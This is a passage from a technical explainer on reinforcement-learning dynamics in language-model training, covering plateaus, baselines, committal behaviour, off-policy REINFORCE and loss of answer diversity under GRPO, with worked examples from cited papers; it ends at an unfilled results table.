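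As in the two-action equation, the REINFORCE gradient on a prompt is proportional to u(1 − u), where u is the success rate. In supervised learning, which supplies the right answer, the gradient is proportional to 1 − u. REINFORCE has the extra factor of u because the policy has to sample the right answer itself, which it does with probability u. At a success rate of 1%, the factor is 0.0099 for REINFORCE and 0.99 for supervised learning.

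The second ingredient is interference, where improving on one task makes another worse. In the example, the two prompts share a parameter that favours the same action on both. If the success rates are 10% and 40%, Schaul and colleagues' equations show the higher rate rising by 0.094 per unit of time and the lower one falling by 0.005. The weaker task starts to improve only when the model has nearly mastered the stronger one, and by then success on the weaker task may be so rare that progress on it almost stops. The learning curve shows a long plateau before it rises again.

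Removing either the interference or the coupling eliminated the plateaus. The interference ended when each task had its own parameters, and the coupling ended when training used uniformly random actions or supervised learning. With both present and a poor starting policy, about 20% of runs had a period when total performance changed at a rate of 0.00001 or less. With eight tasks, runs went through successive plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues caution that many larger systems show no plateaus, perhaps because their tasks help one another or because common training techniques reduce the interference.

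In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a language model with 4 billion parameters, using mathematics problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. When the model trained on one such problem alone, its reward stayed at zero until it succeeded by chance, and then it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made it learn the hard one much more slowly. Adding an equally easy problem that was closely related to the hard one did less harm. In a larger test with 256 easy and 256 hard problems, the model improved faster on the hard ones at first, but levelled off at a lower success rate, than when it trained without the easy ones.

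The comparison between related and unrelated problems is good evidence of interference because both kinds were equally easy at the start. However, it comes from one small model, and the experiment did not measure whether the gradients conflicted.

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked correct solutions that a model wrote before training, and found that training on verifiable rewards made many of them less likely. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the model's pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 sampled answers is correct, was lower than before training. They attribute this to interference between problems. The old solutions would also become less likely if the model settled on one correct solution to each problem and dropped the others, so this is weaker evidence than Qu and colleagues' comparison.

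### Making larger updates near certainty

REINFORCE normally changes the logit of a sampled action a by α(r − b)(1 − π(a)). If π(a) is 99.99%, the last factor is 0.0001, so even a surprising reward barely changes the logit. One proposed remedy changes how much a single sample can move a policy that is this close to certain.

*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) drops that factor. Its estimator changes the sampled action's logit by α(r − b) and leaves the other logits alone. If the baseline is exactly the average reward, the average update stays the same because advantages average to zero, but individual updates become far larger when the policy is nearly certain. Noise in the reward then makes the dominant action's logit wander at random until it falls far enough for the policy to sample other actions. A baseline that is too high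 also helps, because every sample of the dominant action then lowers its logit.

Garg and colleagues tested whether a policy could escape a worse action. They used three actions with average rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and started the policy with a 99.99% probability of choosing one of the zero-reward actions. With noisy rewards and 1,000 samples, their new estimator found the best action, but the ordinary estimator and the exact gradient did not. When they removed the noise, no method escaped. In another test, a baseline that was too low made the new estimator perform worse than the ordinary one, even when the actions started with equal probabilities.

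These conditions are a poor match for language models trained with GRPO on verifiable rewards. If every response to a prompt fails, the rewards have no noise and the baseline has no excess, so the alternate estimator makes no update either.

### Reducing the weight of rare failures

Another remedy weakens the updates that cause the three-action trap. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, multiplies each update by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 given by

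gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−advantage × surprisal))

where surprisal is −log π(a), which is large for rare actions. The gate is close to 1 for a rare action that does very well and close to 0 for a rare action that does very badly. For an action the policy picks almost every time, it is about one half.

In the example where the second-best action has a probability of 98% and the other two have 1% each, the worst action's gate is 0.025 and the best action's is 0.62. Rare failures now do little to make the second-best action look good. The second-best action's logit falls at a rate of 0.0004, while the best action's rises at 0.0006.

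Mei and Osband prove that this works even when the policy is nearly certain to choose a suboptimal action, provided that each action has its own logit and the best action holds a fair share of the remaining probability. Their bound on the escape time applies to a simplified version that discards every update with a negative advantage. They describe the bound as logarithmic in the ratio of the two actions' starting probabilities, but it is also inversely proportional to the total probability of all actions other than the dominant one. If that total is ten times smaller, the bound is more than ten times larger. Their proof that the simplified version always reaches the best action assumes a different update, which adds each positive advantage to the logit without multiplying it by the action's probability. This removes the popularity effect, which causes much of the delay in escaping.

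The gate also depends on the scale of the rewards. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) calls the method "deliberately biased" and notes that the scale and baseline of the advantages matter more than in an ordinary policy gradient. Dividing all three rewards in the example by 100 brings every gate close to one half, and the second-best action's logit again rises about six times as fast as the best action's. The gate would therefore have little effect when reward-model scores differ only slightly, unless developers rescaled the rewards first.

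When situations share parameters, the gate can lock a policy into a worse action. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, a policy faces two situations equally often and must take a certain action with the same probability p in both. The action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, while the alternative always earns 0. The action earns −45 on average, so the best policy never takes it, and the ordinary gradient drives p to zero. The simplified gate discards the updates in which the action earns −100. It still learns from the alternative's positive advantage in that situation, which pushes p down, but the first situation pushes p up, and the two balance at p = 1/11. The policy stays there permanently, with an average reward of about −4. The ordinary gate settles near p = 0.116, which is slightly worse.

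Mei and Osband's test on handwritten digits also used shared parameters. They first trained the network for up to 10,000 steps to give the same digit for every image, then rewarded correct answers for 10,000 steps. With the ordinary gradient, a longer first stage led to more errors at the end, but with the gate it hardly changed the error rate. The result, averaged over 100 runs for each setting, suggests that the counterexample's severe conflict is not typical of digit classification. A language model may face more conflicts of that kind.

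### Supplying the missing successes

Reweighting sampled responses can't help if none of them succeeds. Schaul and colleagues point out that mixing in 10% random actions would keep some learning signal even when a policy performs very badly. That can work when the policy chooses among a handful of actions, but random changes to a long mathematical argument will almost never produce a correct one. Qu and colleagues found that an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, made their model's output increasingly erratic without making more of the hard problems solvable.

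They had more success by adding the opening of a human-written solution to the prompt. For each hard problem, they looked for the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once, then trained the model on the problem both with and without that opening. What the model learned with the opening also helped it solve the problem without one. It solved 10% more of the hard problems within 16 attempts than after standard training, and the gains persisted when easy problems were mixed in. The method requires a written solution to each hard problem, so it can't recover a good response if nobody has supplied one.

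## Variance, baselines and early commitment

A policy can get stuck on a worse action even when every update follows the exact gradient. Training on sampled responses adds another risk, because a few unlucky samples early on can make a worse action so common that the better one seldom appears again. That risk depends partly on the baseline, the number REINFORCE subtracts from the reward before each update. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but it determines which samples raise an action's probability and which lower it.

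### When every sampled response gains

Suppose a model has three possible responses, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Each has a probability of one third, and the learning rate is 0.1. The table gives the probability of the sampled response after one update.

| Sampled response | No baseline | Baseline of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best (reward 3) | 40.3% | 35.6% |
| Middle (reward 2) | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Worst (reward 1) | 35.6% | 31.1% |

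Without a baseline, every response becomes more likely when the model samples it, including the worst, because even the worst response's reward of 1 is above zero. The worst response still becomes less likely on average, falling from 33.3% to 32.2%, because its probability drops whenever the model samples one of the others. This correction only works if the model keeps sampling the others. If it happens to sample the worst response five times in a row, that response's probability rises to 44% without a baseline, but falls to 23% with a baseline of 2.

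### How noisy a sampled update is

Write s for the score function of the sampled response and ‖s‖ for its length. The variance of a gradient estimate from one sample, added up over all parameters, is

variance = E[(r − b)² ‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖²

where E is the average over responses drawn from the policy. Only the first term contains the baseline b, and it is smallest when

b* = E[r ‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²]

This minimum-variance baseline is a weighted average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses whose score functions have larger norms. Under a softmax policy, these norms are largest for the rarest responses. The usual baseline, the average reward, weights responses only by their probability.

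The average reward and the minimum-variance baseline can differ widely. If one response earns 1, the other earns 0, and the policy picks the better one with probability p, the average reward is p and the minimum-variance baseline is 1 − p. They are equal only when p is 50%. The next table shows how much the better response's lead in logits grows in one update when p is 90% and the learning rate is 0.1.

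| Baseline | Better response sampled | Worse response sampled | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 (minimum variance) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 0.9 (average reward) | 0.002 | 0.162 | 0.048 |

All three baselines give an average growth of 0.018, but subtracting the average reward makes the update eight times as noisy as subtracting nothing. In this example, it adds noise whenever p is above two thirds. However, it also cancels any constant added to all the rewards. If both rewards were 100 higher, the standard deviation would rise from 0.006 to 6 without a baseline, but would stay at 0.048 with the average reward as the baseline.

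Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, write the average reward as b* minus Cov(r, ‖s‖²) / E[‖s‖²]. As training makes high-reward responses common, their score functions shrink, so the covariance becomes negative and the average reward tends to be a higher baseline than b*. Chung and colleagues found that this difference can matter more than the extra noise.

### Equal variance, different results

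The standard view is that baselines help because they reduce variance. It rests on a general result about following noisy gradients. If L is a limit on how sharply the objective curves, one step with learning rate α raises the expected reward by at least

(α − Lα²/2) ‖∇J‖² − (Lα²/2) × variance

The baseline affects this guarantee only through the variance. Two baselines with the same variance should therefore do about equally well.

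Chung and colleagues tested this prediction. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so baselines of b* + 0.5 and b* − 0.5 give the same variance. They compared the two on a problem with three actions and fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They started the policy with a probability of about 0.6% for the best action, 12% for the second-best and 88% for the worst, and trained it with the natural gradient at a learning rate of 0.025.

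With the lower baseline, policies quickly put nearly all their probability on one action, and in some of the 15 runs that was the action worth 0.7 instead of the best one. Every run with the higher baseline ended on the best action. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline ended on the wrong action. Using the average reward as the baseline led every run to the best action, but slowly enough that Chung and colleagues gave it twice as many steps in a larger set of 40 runs.

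The sign of r − b explains the difference. A low baseline makes r − b positive for most samples, so the update usually makes the sampled action more likely, even if it was a poor one. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes r − b negative for most samples, so the sampled action usually loses probability to the others and the policy keeps exploring.

The initial action probabilities also mattered. When all three actions began with equal probabilities, the minimum-variance and average-reward baselines both performed very well, but the low baseline still led some runs to the wrong action. Every run with the high baseline found the best action, although rewards fluctuated more.

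Chung and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a grid of four rooms, where the best goal was in the furthest room and nearer rooms held less rewarding goals. Under the natural gradient, lower baselines made the policy lose its randomness faster, and with a baseline of b* − 1 it ended up reaching no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines generally led to higher rewards, but the policy did not fully settle on the best route. With the plain gradient, the same shifts in the baseline made little difference. When Chung and colleagues scaled the shifts to the size of the updates, higher baselines kept the policy more random but reduced its rewards. A higher baseline is therefore not always better, even when it prevents early commitment.

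### Permanent failure under the natural gradient

The proofs that a policy can settle permanently on the wrong action concern the natural gradient. When the policy samples action a, the natural gradient adds α(r − b)/π(a) to that action's logit, while the plain gradient adds α(r − b)(1 − π(a)). If π(a) is 99%, the natural step is about 100 times as large, so the natural gradient can keep raising the logit of a nearly certain action without the steps shrinking toward zero.

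Chung and colleagues show that a baseline can lead a policy to commit to the worse of two actions. In their example, the actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline is −1. Sampling the worse action gives r − b = 1, so its probability rises even though its reward is 0. They ran 100 policies for 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The share that ended on the worse action was 5% at the lowest rate, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the highest.

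A run can even pick the worse action at every step forever. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the policy starts with a 50% chance of picking each action. Picking the worse action once raises its probability to 73%, a second pick raises it to 84%, and a third to 91%. The product of these probabilities, starting with the initial 50% and continuing forever, is about 24%, so roughly one run in four never tries the better action.

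With two actions, removing the noise solves the problem. The baseline 1 − p gives zero variance under the natural gradient as well, so every sample raises the better action's log-odds by α. Chung and colleagues also proved that shifting this baseline by a fixed amount of less than 1 in either direction still leads to the better action, while a downward shift of more than 1 can lead to permanent failure. For an upward shift of 1 or more, they proved only that the better action's log-odds eventually pass any given level, not that they stay above it.

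With three actions, reducing variance can be the wrong aim. Chung and colleagues' main theorem is that, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy with positive probability, while a noisier baseline leads to the best policy with probability 1. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, and sampling the second-best action then makes that action more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives only the best action a positive update, so every sample moves the policy towards the best action, whichever action was sampled. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the top two rewards, so it is more a counterexample to the standard view than a practical method.

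Another way to avoid early commitment is to sample actions from a distribution other than the policy being trained. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient converges to the best action with any bounded baseline if training keeps sampling every action often enough and corrects for the altered sampling. The lowest sampling probability can shrink over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t. Mixing the policy with uniformly random choices meets this condition when there are only a few actions.

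### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, introduced a measure of how fast an update rule commits. Suppose that the policy samples the same action a at every step, and let π_t(a) be its probability after t steps. The committal rate κ is the largest power for which the remaining probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ:

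κ = sup { c ≥ 0 : t^c (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded as t grows }

If the total probability of the other actions shrinks as 1/t^p, the critical value of p is 1. When that probability is 1/t at step t, the chance of sampling none of them from step 2 to step T is 1/T, which tends to zero, so the policy will eventually try another action. When it is 1/t², the chance tends to one half, so half of such runs would never try another action.

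When rewards are positive, the natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate, because the probability left for other actions shrinks exponentially. The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1. Its factor 1 − π(a) shrinks the step as the policy approaches certainty, so the policy commits just slowly enough to keep sampling other actions.

This reverses the ranking of the two methods. With exact gradients, the natural gradient converges to the best action exponentially fast, while the plain gradient converges only at a rate of 1/t. With sampled gradients, the plain method still converges to the best action, but the natural gradient can fail to. Mei, Dai and colleagues show that the same reversal occurs for a method that divides each gradient by its length. They also prove that if a method's only information about which action is best comes from its own samples,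 it can converge faster than 1/t only with some chance of permanent failure. Their analysis assumes that each action's reward is free of noise.

One response is to accept the risk, train several policies independently and keep the best. If each policy has a 22% chance of failing, all five in a group would fail about 0.05% of the time. Mei, Dai and colleagues develop an ensemble method based on this principle, though training five copies of a large language model would be expensive.

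### What subtracting the average reward does

The natural gradient method may never reach the best action without a baseline, but it does so with probability 1 when it subtracts the average reward. Lower variance can't explain this difference, because *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proves that the variance grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty, with or without the baseline.

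They attribute the improvement to smaller updates for the dominant action. When one action has nearly all the probability, the average reward nearly equals that action's reward, so its advantage is close to zero. For rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage is at most 1 − π(a). If the policy keeps sampling this action, the action's logit grows like log t instead of t, which lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1.

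Suppose a policy picks an action worth 0.9 in 99% of cases and one worth 1.0 in the other 1%. Without a baseline, each sample of the common action counts as a gain of 0.9. With the average reward of 0.901 as the baseline, the same sample counts as a loss of 0.001. When the policy samples the better action, REINFORCE divides that action's advantage of 0.099 by its probability of 0.01, which pushes the policy strongly toward that action.

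The guarantee requires the baseline to be the true average reward, which training can normally only estimate. If rewards are noisy, the proof also requires a learning rate that depends on the true advantages and shrinks over time. Even with the guarantee, recovery can be slow. In a simulation with 20 actions, Mei, Chung and colleagues started a policy with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best action, which had an average reward of about 0.95, compared with about 0.97 for the best. Individual rewards varied by far more than this gap, with the best action giving either about −2.03 or about 3.97. The policy took about 8 million steps to move away from the second-best action.

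### Plain gradients and the learning rate

Plain REINFORCE with a softmax policy doesn't share the natural gradient's permanent failures. Chung and colleagues proved that with two actions, its probability of choosing the better one tends to 1, whatever the baseline. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved convergence with several actions and a small constant learning rate by showing that the noise in the updates vanishes by itself as the policy becomes more certain. *Small steps no more* extended this result to any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward.

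The argument for any constant learning rate first shows by contradiction that the policy can't settle on sampling a single action forever. If the policy sampled only action a after some point, the logits of the other actions could change by only a limited total amount. The steps for action a contain the factor 1 − π(a), and these factors would add up to a finite number, so action a's logit would also stay finite. Every other action would therefore keep a probability above some fixed level, and the policy would sample the others again, which contradicts the assumption. Further steps show that the policy must keep sampling the best action and that it eventually converges to that action.

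Convergence can take a very long time. Suppose there are two actions, and the baseline always gives the worse one an advantage of 1. If the policy keeps sampling the worse action, the better one's probability falls roughly as 1/(2αt), where α is the learning rate and t is the number of samples so far. The chance of drawing T such samples in a row falls roughly as T^(−1/(2α)), which is about 0.25 for a learning rate of 5 and a million samples. So although convergence is certain, a substantial share of runs could finish without trying the better action.

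Simulations show the same gap between theory and practice. *Small steps no more* used four actions with average rewards between −0.4 and 0.2. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. After a million steps, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 was still far from the best reward, as were three of the ten at 1,000. Chung and colleagues also found that some plain-gradient runs with a low baseline did not reach the best action in the time allowed, even when all actions started with equal probability.

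More moderate learning rates can also cause problems when the reward gap is small. Baudry and colleagues used two actions that each gave a reward of +1 or −1, with averages of 0.1 and 0. They trained 10,000 policies without a baseline for 20,000 steps each, and counted a run as a failure if it lost more reward than random choice would have.

| Learning rate | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06% |
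| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% |

With ten actions, most runs either converged well or kept neglecting the best action. At a learning rate of 0.5, about 30% kept neglecting it. Averaging over runs hides this split, so a method that succeeds in most runs and fails badly in the rest can look mediocre.

Researchers disagree about how small the learning rate must be with many actions. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that the limit is about twice the reward gap divided by the number of actions. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves that below a limit of this form, the total reward lost grows only logarithmically with time. For ten actions, a smallest gap of 0.01 and rewards with a variance of 1, the limit is 0.002. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a similar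 guarantee under a far stricter limit, roughly the square of the smallest gap divided by the product of 120, the largest gap and a logarithm. In the same example, with a largest gap of 1 and a million steps, this limit is about 0.00000005.

The two results are compatible because Jia and Ouyang's guarantee includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions. In the example, at half their limit, the constant exceeds 10²⁴ when the largest gap is 1, so the guarantee is of no use for a run of a million steps. The stricter condition guards against Lattimore's earlier example, in which chance determines which of two good actions the policy favours while it is still abandoning many bad ones.

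Once the better action has the higher probability, larger steps are much safer. Both *Small steps no more* and Lattimore's analysis suggest raising the learning rate as training proceeds, although Lattimore notes that the safe time to raise it can't be identified during training, because the best action is unknown.

These results assume that every action has its own logit. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result for any constant learning rate to policies that compute their logits from shared features, under certain conditions on those features. Such policies are closer to neural networks, but a language model also has nonlinear layers and is usually trained with an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradients.

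### Baselines from a group of responses

Sampling several responses to a prompt gives an estimate of the model's average reward on that prompt. The leave-one-out baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other responses in the group. Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed it in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), and Ahmadian and colleagues later used it to train language models on human preferences. Subtracting this baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because the other responses are independent of the one it applies to.

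If one response in a group of four is correct, its leave-one-out advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong response gets 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. Subtracting the mean of the whole group, as GRPO does before any division, shrinks each advantage by a quarter but leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

Both baselines estimate the average reward, so they should reduce committal behaviour in the same way. If all the sampled responses are correct, none becomes more likely. With a baseline of zero, each would become more likely, and the model would drift towards whichever correct responses it happened to sample.

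However, a group baseline can't help when no response in the group is correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response and produce no update. The theoretical guarantees for the average-reward baseline assume that training runs long enough for the rare success to appear.

It is also uncertain which theory fits language models best. On the first update from a batch, GRPO without its division follows the plain gradient, for which permanent failure is not a concern when each action has its own logit. But Mei, Dai and colleagues note that researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural gradient, and several updates on one batch move GRPO closer to PPO. The proofs of permanent failure therefore don't apply directly, but developers can test for this risk by repeating a run with different random seeds.

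### Baselines with old samples

The argument that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged requires on-policy sampling. Developers often train on responses from an earlier version of the model, or from another model, because generating new ones takes a lot of compute. If they do not correct for the difference, the baseline changes where training ends up.

Suppose that a fixed dataset contains equal numbers of "Milo" and "Luna" responses, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. Write μ(a) for a response's share of the data and R for the average reward in the data, here 0.95. On average, each logit moves at the rate

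μ(a)(r(a) − b) − π(a)(R − b)

If the data came from the current policy, μ(a) would equal π(a) and b would cancel. With fixed data it doesn't.

| Baseline | Final probability of "Milo" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.8 | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | approaches 100% |
| 2 | approaches 100% from a start above 47.6%, and 0% from a start below it |

A low baseline keeps the model close to the data, much as supervised fine-tuning would, with a slight preference for better responses. Raising the baseline strengthens that preference. But when the baseline is higher than R, the last term changes sign and adds to each logit in proportion to the response's current probability, which favours responses that are already common. A high enough baseline can therefore lock in the worse response.

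This is the opposite of the on-policy result, in which low baselines cause early commitment. In on-policy training, pushing down a bad response makes the model sample it less, so it gets pushed down less often. With a fixed dataset, the same bad response keeps appearing in training, so its logit keeps falling long after the model has stopped producing it.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) analyse this method in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that training improves on the policy that produced the data if the baseline is below that policy's average reward. They also run experiments on simple choice problems and on language models learning to reason. The results support giving more weight to successes than to failures when the data are old.

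*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) limits the effect of failures in a different way. It gives successes their full weight, but multiplies the update for each failure by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, capped at 1. As a failed response becomes less likely, its updates shrink. On-policy training has a similar effect because it samples unlikely responses less often. Le Roux and colleagues found that this method kept training stable even without a KL penalty, and that using failures as well as successes improved accuracy on mathematics problems.

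They also found that the baseline acts like a change in the ratio of successes to failures in the dataset. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, a baseline of −0.5 gives them weights of magnitude 1.5 and 0.5, as if the dataset had three times as many successes for each failure.

### Training only on successes or only on failures

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a baseline of 0 means the update uses only the successes and makes them more likely, while a baseline of 1 means it uses only the failures and makes them less likely. The two should be equivalent on average, since the average on-policy update doesn't depend on the baseline.

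In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared training on only successful samples with training on only failed ones, using two language models and mathematics problems. Training only on successes improved accuracy on a single attempt, but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would be correct. Training only on failures improved on the original model at every number of attempts tested, up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO.

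Sampling noise offers one explanation. Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 60%, and two different correct solutions with probabilities of 30% and 10%. The average update widens the gap between the two correct solutions' logits by 0.12 times the learning rate, whether training uses only successes or only failures. The variation around that average is very different:

- Under success-only training, sampling the common solution widens the gap by 0.8 times the learning rate, and sampling the rare one narrows it by 1.2 times.
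- Under failure-only training, each wrong answer widens the gap by 0.2 times the learning rate, and the correct solutions cause no change when the model samples them.

The variance is about 33 times larger with success-only training than with failure-only training. Chance can therefore push the model towards one correct solution much more easily, which would leave it with fewer ways to solve a problem on later attempts. Failure-only training also stops changing the model once it always answers correctly, whereas success-only training keeps strengthening whichever correct solutions the model samples.

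Zhu and colleagues' analysis of the gradients supports part of this account. They found that penalising a wrong answer redistributes its probability to the alternatives according to how likely the model already made them, so the training refines existing knowledge instead of adding new behaviour. But their comparison doesn't establish that sampling noise causes the difference between the two methods. The methods can also diverge if the optimiser rescales gradients or if several updates use the same batch. A stricter test would increase the number of samples per update and hold everything else fixed. If noise is responsible, the difference should shrink.

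## Loss of variety among equally correct answers

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "Name a prime number between 24 and 36". The correct answers are 29 and 31, and an automatic check gives either one a reward of 1 and anything else a reward of 0. A model that always answers 29 earns an average reward of 1, and so does a model that gives each number half the time. As Lochab and colleagues point out, expected reward is therefore the same however the model divides its probability among correct answers. The division depends on where training starts and on which answers the model happens to sample.

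Losing variety often does no harm, since one correct answer is enough. It matters when someone wants several different drafts or hypotheses. It can also lower accuracy if a method the model drops on one problem is the only one that would work on another.

### Three causes of concentration

A policy can concentrate on one answer for three reasons:

- A reward gap moves probability towards the answer with the higher average reward. There is no gap between 29 and 31.
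- The popularity effect gives a larger expected update to an answer that the model already samples often.
- Sampling drift moves the policy towards whichever answers happened to come up, even if the average update favours none of them.

The average update shows what the popularity effect does without any drift. Let Z be the total probability of the correct answers, which is also the average reward. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1 − Z, so its logit rises at the rate π(a)(1 − Z). The logarithm of the ratio between the two correct answers grows at the rate

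(π(29) − π(31))(1 − Z)

If the two answers are equally likely, they stay equally likely. If the model never makes a mistake, their probabilities don't change. Otherwise the more common answer pulls further ahead, but more and more slowly as the wrong answers disappear.

The table applies these equations to a model that starts with a 60% chance of giving the wrong answer 27. As before, t is the learning rate times the number of updates.

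| t | 29 | 31 | 27 (wrong) | Ratio of 29 to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3 |
| 3 | 54% | 12% | 34% | 4 |
| 59 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 24 |
| 521 | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 74 |

The popularity effect reduces variety most while the model is still learning to avoid the wrong answer. After that, the ratio grows roughly with the square root of training time, so training a hundred times longer makes it about ten times larger. With many different wrong answers, it grows faster, eventually almost in proportion to training time.

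The starting error rate strongly affects how much variety is lost. If the model starts at 72% for 29, 24% for 31 and 4% for the wrong answer, 27, then 29 goes from 3 times as likely as 31 to only 4.9 times as likely by the time errors fall to 1%. GRPO follows the same path on average, but faster.

Sampling drift is easiest to see in the linear reward-inaction rule, which comes from early research on learning automata and changes the policy only after a favourable response. If two actions always get a favourable response, the average change in their probabilities is zero, but each step still moves the policy towards the action it sampled. The movement stops only when one action has all the probability, so every run eventually loses one of two equally good actions. An action that starts at 75% ends up with all the probability in 75% of runs.

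Subtracting the average reward prevents this drift when all the answers are correct, but not when some are wrong. If a GRPO group contains two 29s and two 27s, the update raises the logit of 29 and leaves the logit of 31 unchanged, only because 31 was not sampled.

### A cycle that starts from chance

Lochab and colleagues describe how these effects combine in a four-step cycle:

1. The model samples correct answers unevenly. If a prompt has three equally likely correct answers and a batch contains six correct responses, they split evenly only 12% of the time.
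2. Common answers get larger updates. GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage, so an answer that appears four times gets four times the total push of one that appears once.
3. The ratio between the answers widens, which makes the next batch more uneven.
4. Some answers become too rare to sample. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

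The cycle was tested on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. Training used GRPO for 300 steps, with five random seeds for each of three starting ratios among the correct outputs.

| Starting ratio | Output that came to dominate |
|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | the initially most likely one, in all five runs |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | the initially most likely one, in all five runs |
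| 1 : 1 : 1 | a different one depending on the seed (three runs, one run and one run) |

The even start separates the two causes. At first the average update favours none of the three outputs, so only sampling drift can break the tie. Once one output is ahead, the popularity effect adds to its lead. With a head start of just 1.5 to 1.2, the popularity effect decided the winner every time. The total probability of the correct outputs stayed high throughout, so the average reward would not have shown the loss of variety.

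Lochab and colleagues prove that the log-ratio between two correct answers grows, on average, in proportion to the gap between their probabilities. They conclude that the growth speeds up as the gap widens, but this treats the advantage of a correct response as fixed. In a large group, that advantage is √((1 − Z)/Z), where Z is the fraction of responses that are correct. It falls from 1 when half the responses are correct to 0.1 when 99% are, so the growth slows once the model rarely fails.

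They also argue that a correct answer missing from a batch loses probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. This is true only if the correct responses in the batch were more likely, on average, than the wrong ones. When the update mainly lowers the probability of a very common wrong answer, the missing correct answer gains some of the probability that the wrong answer loses.

It is also unclear how the cycle could finish on a single prompt in a real language model. The experiment with 20 outputs sampled the same prompt for 300 steps. Lochab and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models on 10,000 mathematics problems, but went through the problems only twice, with eight responses to each problem each time. Sixteen responses are too few for the cycle to eliminate an answer. If the same mechanism is at work, it must act on habits that many prompts share, such as a preference for algebra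 over geometry. Lochab and colleagues allow for this by treating each "answer" as a cluster of solutions that use the same strategy.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues make the stronger claim that maximising expected reward inevitably makes a policy collapse onto a few outcomes, even without sampling noise and even if the outcomes earn equal rewards. In their account, the popularity effect compounds until one outcome has all the probability.

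However, each average update is the outcome's probability times its advantage. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so Sinha and colleagues' own equation gives an average update of zero, whatever the starting probabilities. If some outcomes earn less, the leading outcome pulls ahead, but its advantage shrinks as the worse outcomes disappear. The ratio then grows as in the prime-number table, not exponentially.

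The rest of the loss must come from sampling noise, which breaks ties between equally likely answers and can enlarge or reverse a small lead. Sinha and colleagues are right that expected reward has no mechanism for restoring balance. If chance moves the model from an even split to a 70% probability of answering 29, the average update won't move it back. But under GRPO the noise also fades as errors disappear, so training can end with a mixture of correct answers. A summary table in the same paper states the milder claim that probability-weighted updates contribute to collapse, which the equations support.

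Their experiment with a small grid also fits the milder claim. A policy could reach two equally rewarded outcomes, one by 35 different paths and the other by 7. It found both early in training, but under GRPO with an entropy bonus it ended up choosing the outcome with 35 paths nearly every time. Since the policy had already found both outcomes, poor exploration can't explain this, but the popularity effect can, because it amplifies the large head start of the outcome with more paths. The experiment doesn't show what would happen from an even start.

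### Giving more weight to rare correct answers

Both teams propose a correction. Lochab and colleagues' method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), keeps the total push that GRPO gives to correct responses but moves some of it to the rarer ones. Suppose the model answers 29 three times as often as 31, and a group contains three 29s and one 31. GRPO gives 75% of the push to 29, while UCPO gives it 70% with the setting that Lochab and colleagues used for language models.

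Since 29 still gets the larger share, the ratio keeps growing under this method, only more slowly (by a fifth, if each answer has its own logit). Like GRPO, the method does nothing when every response in a group is correct. In the experiment with 20 outputs, stronger settings kept the three correct outputs closer to equally likely.

The next table shows language model results, averaged over five sets of competition mathematics problems. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@64 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

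| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
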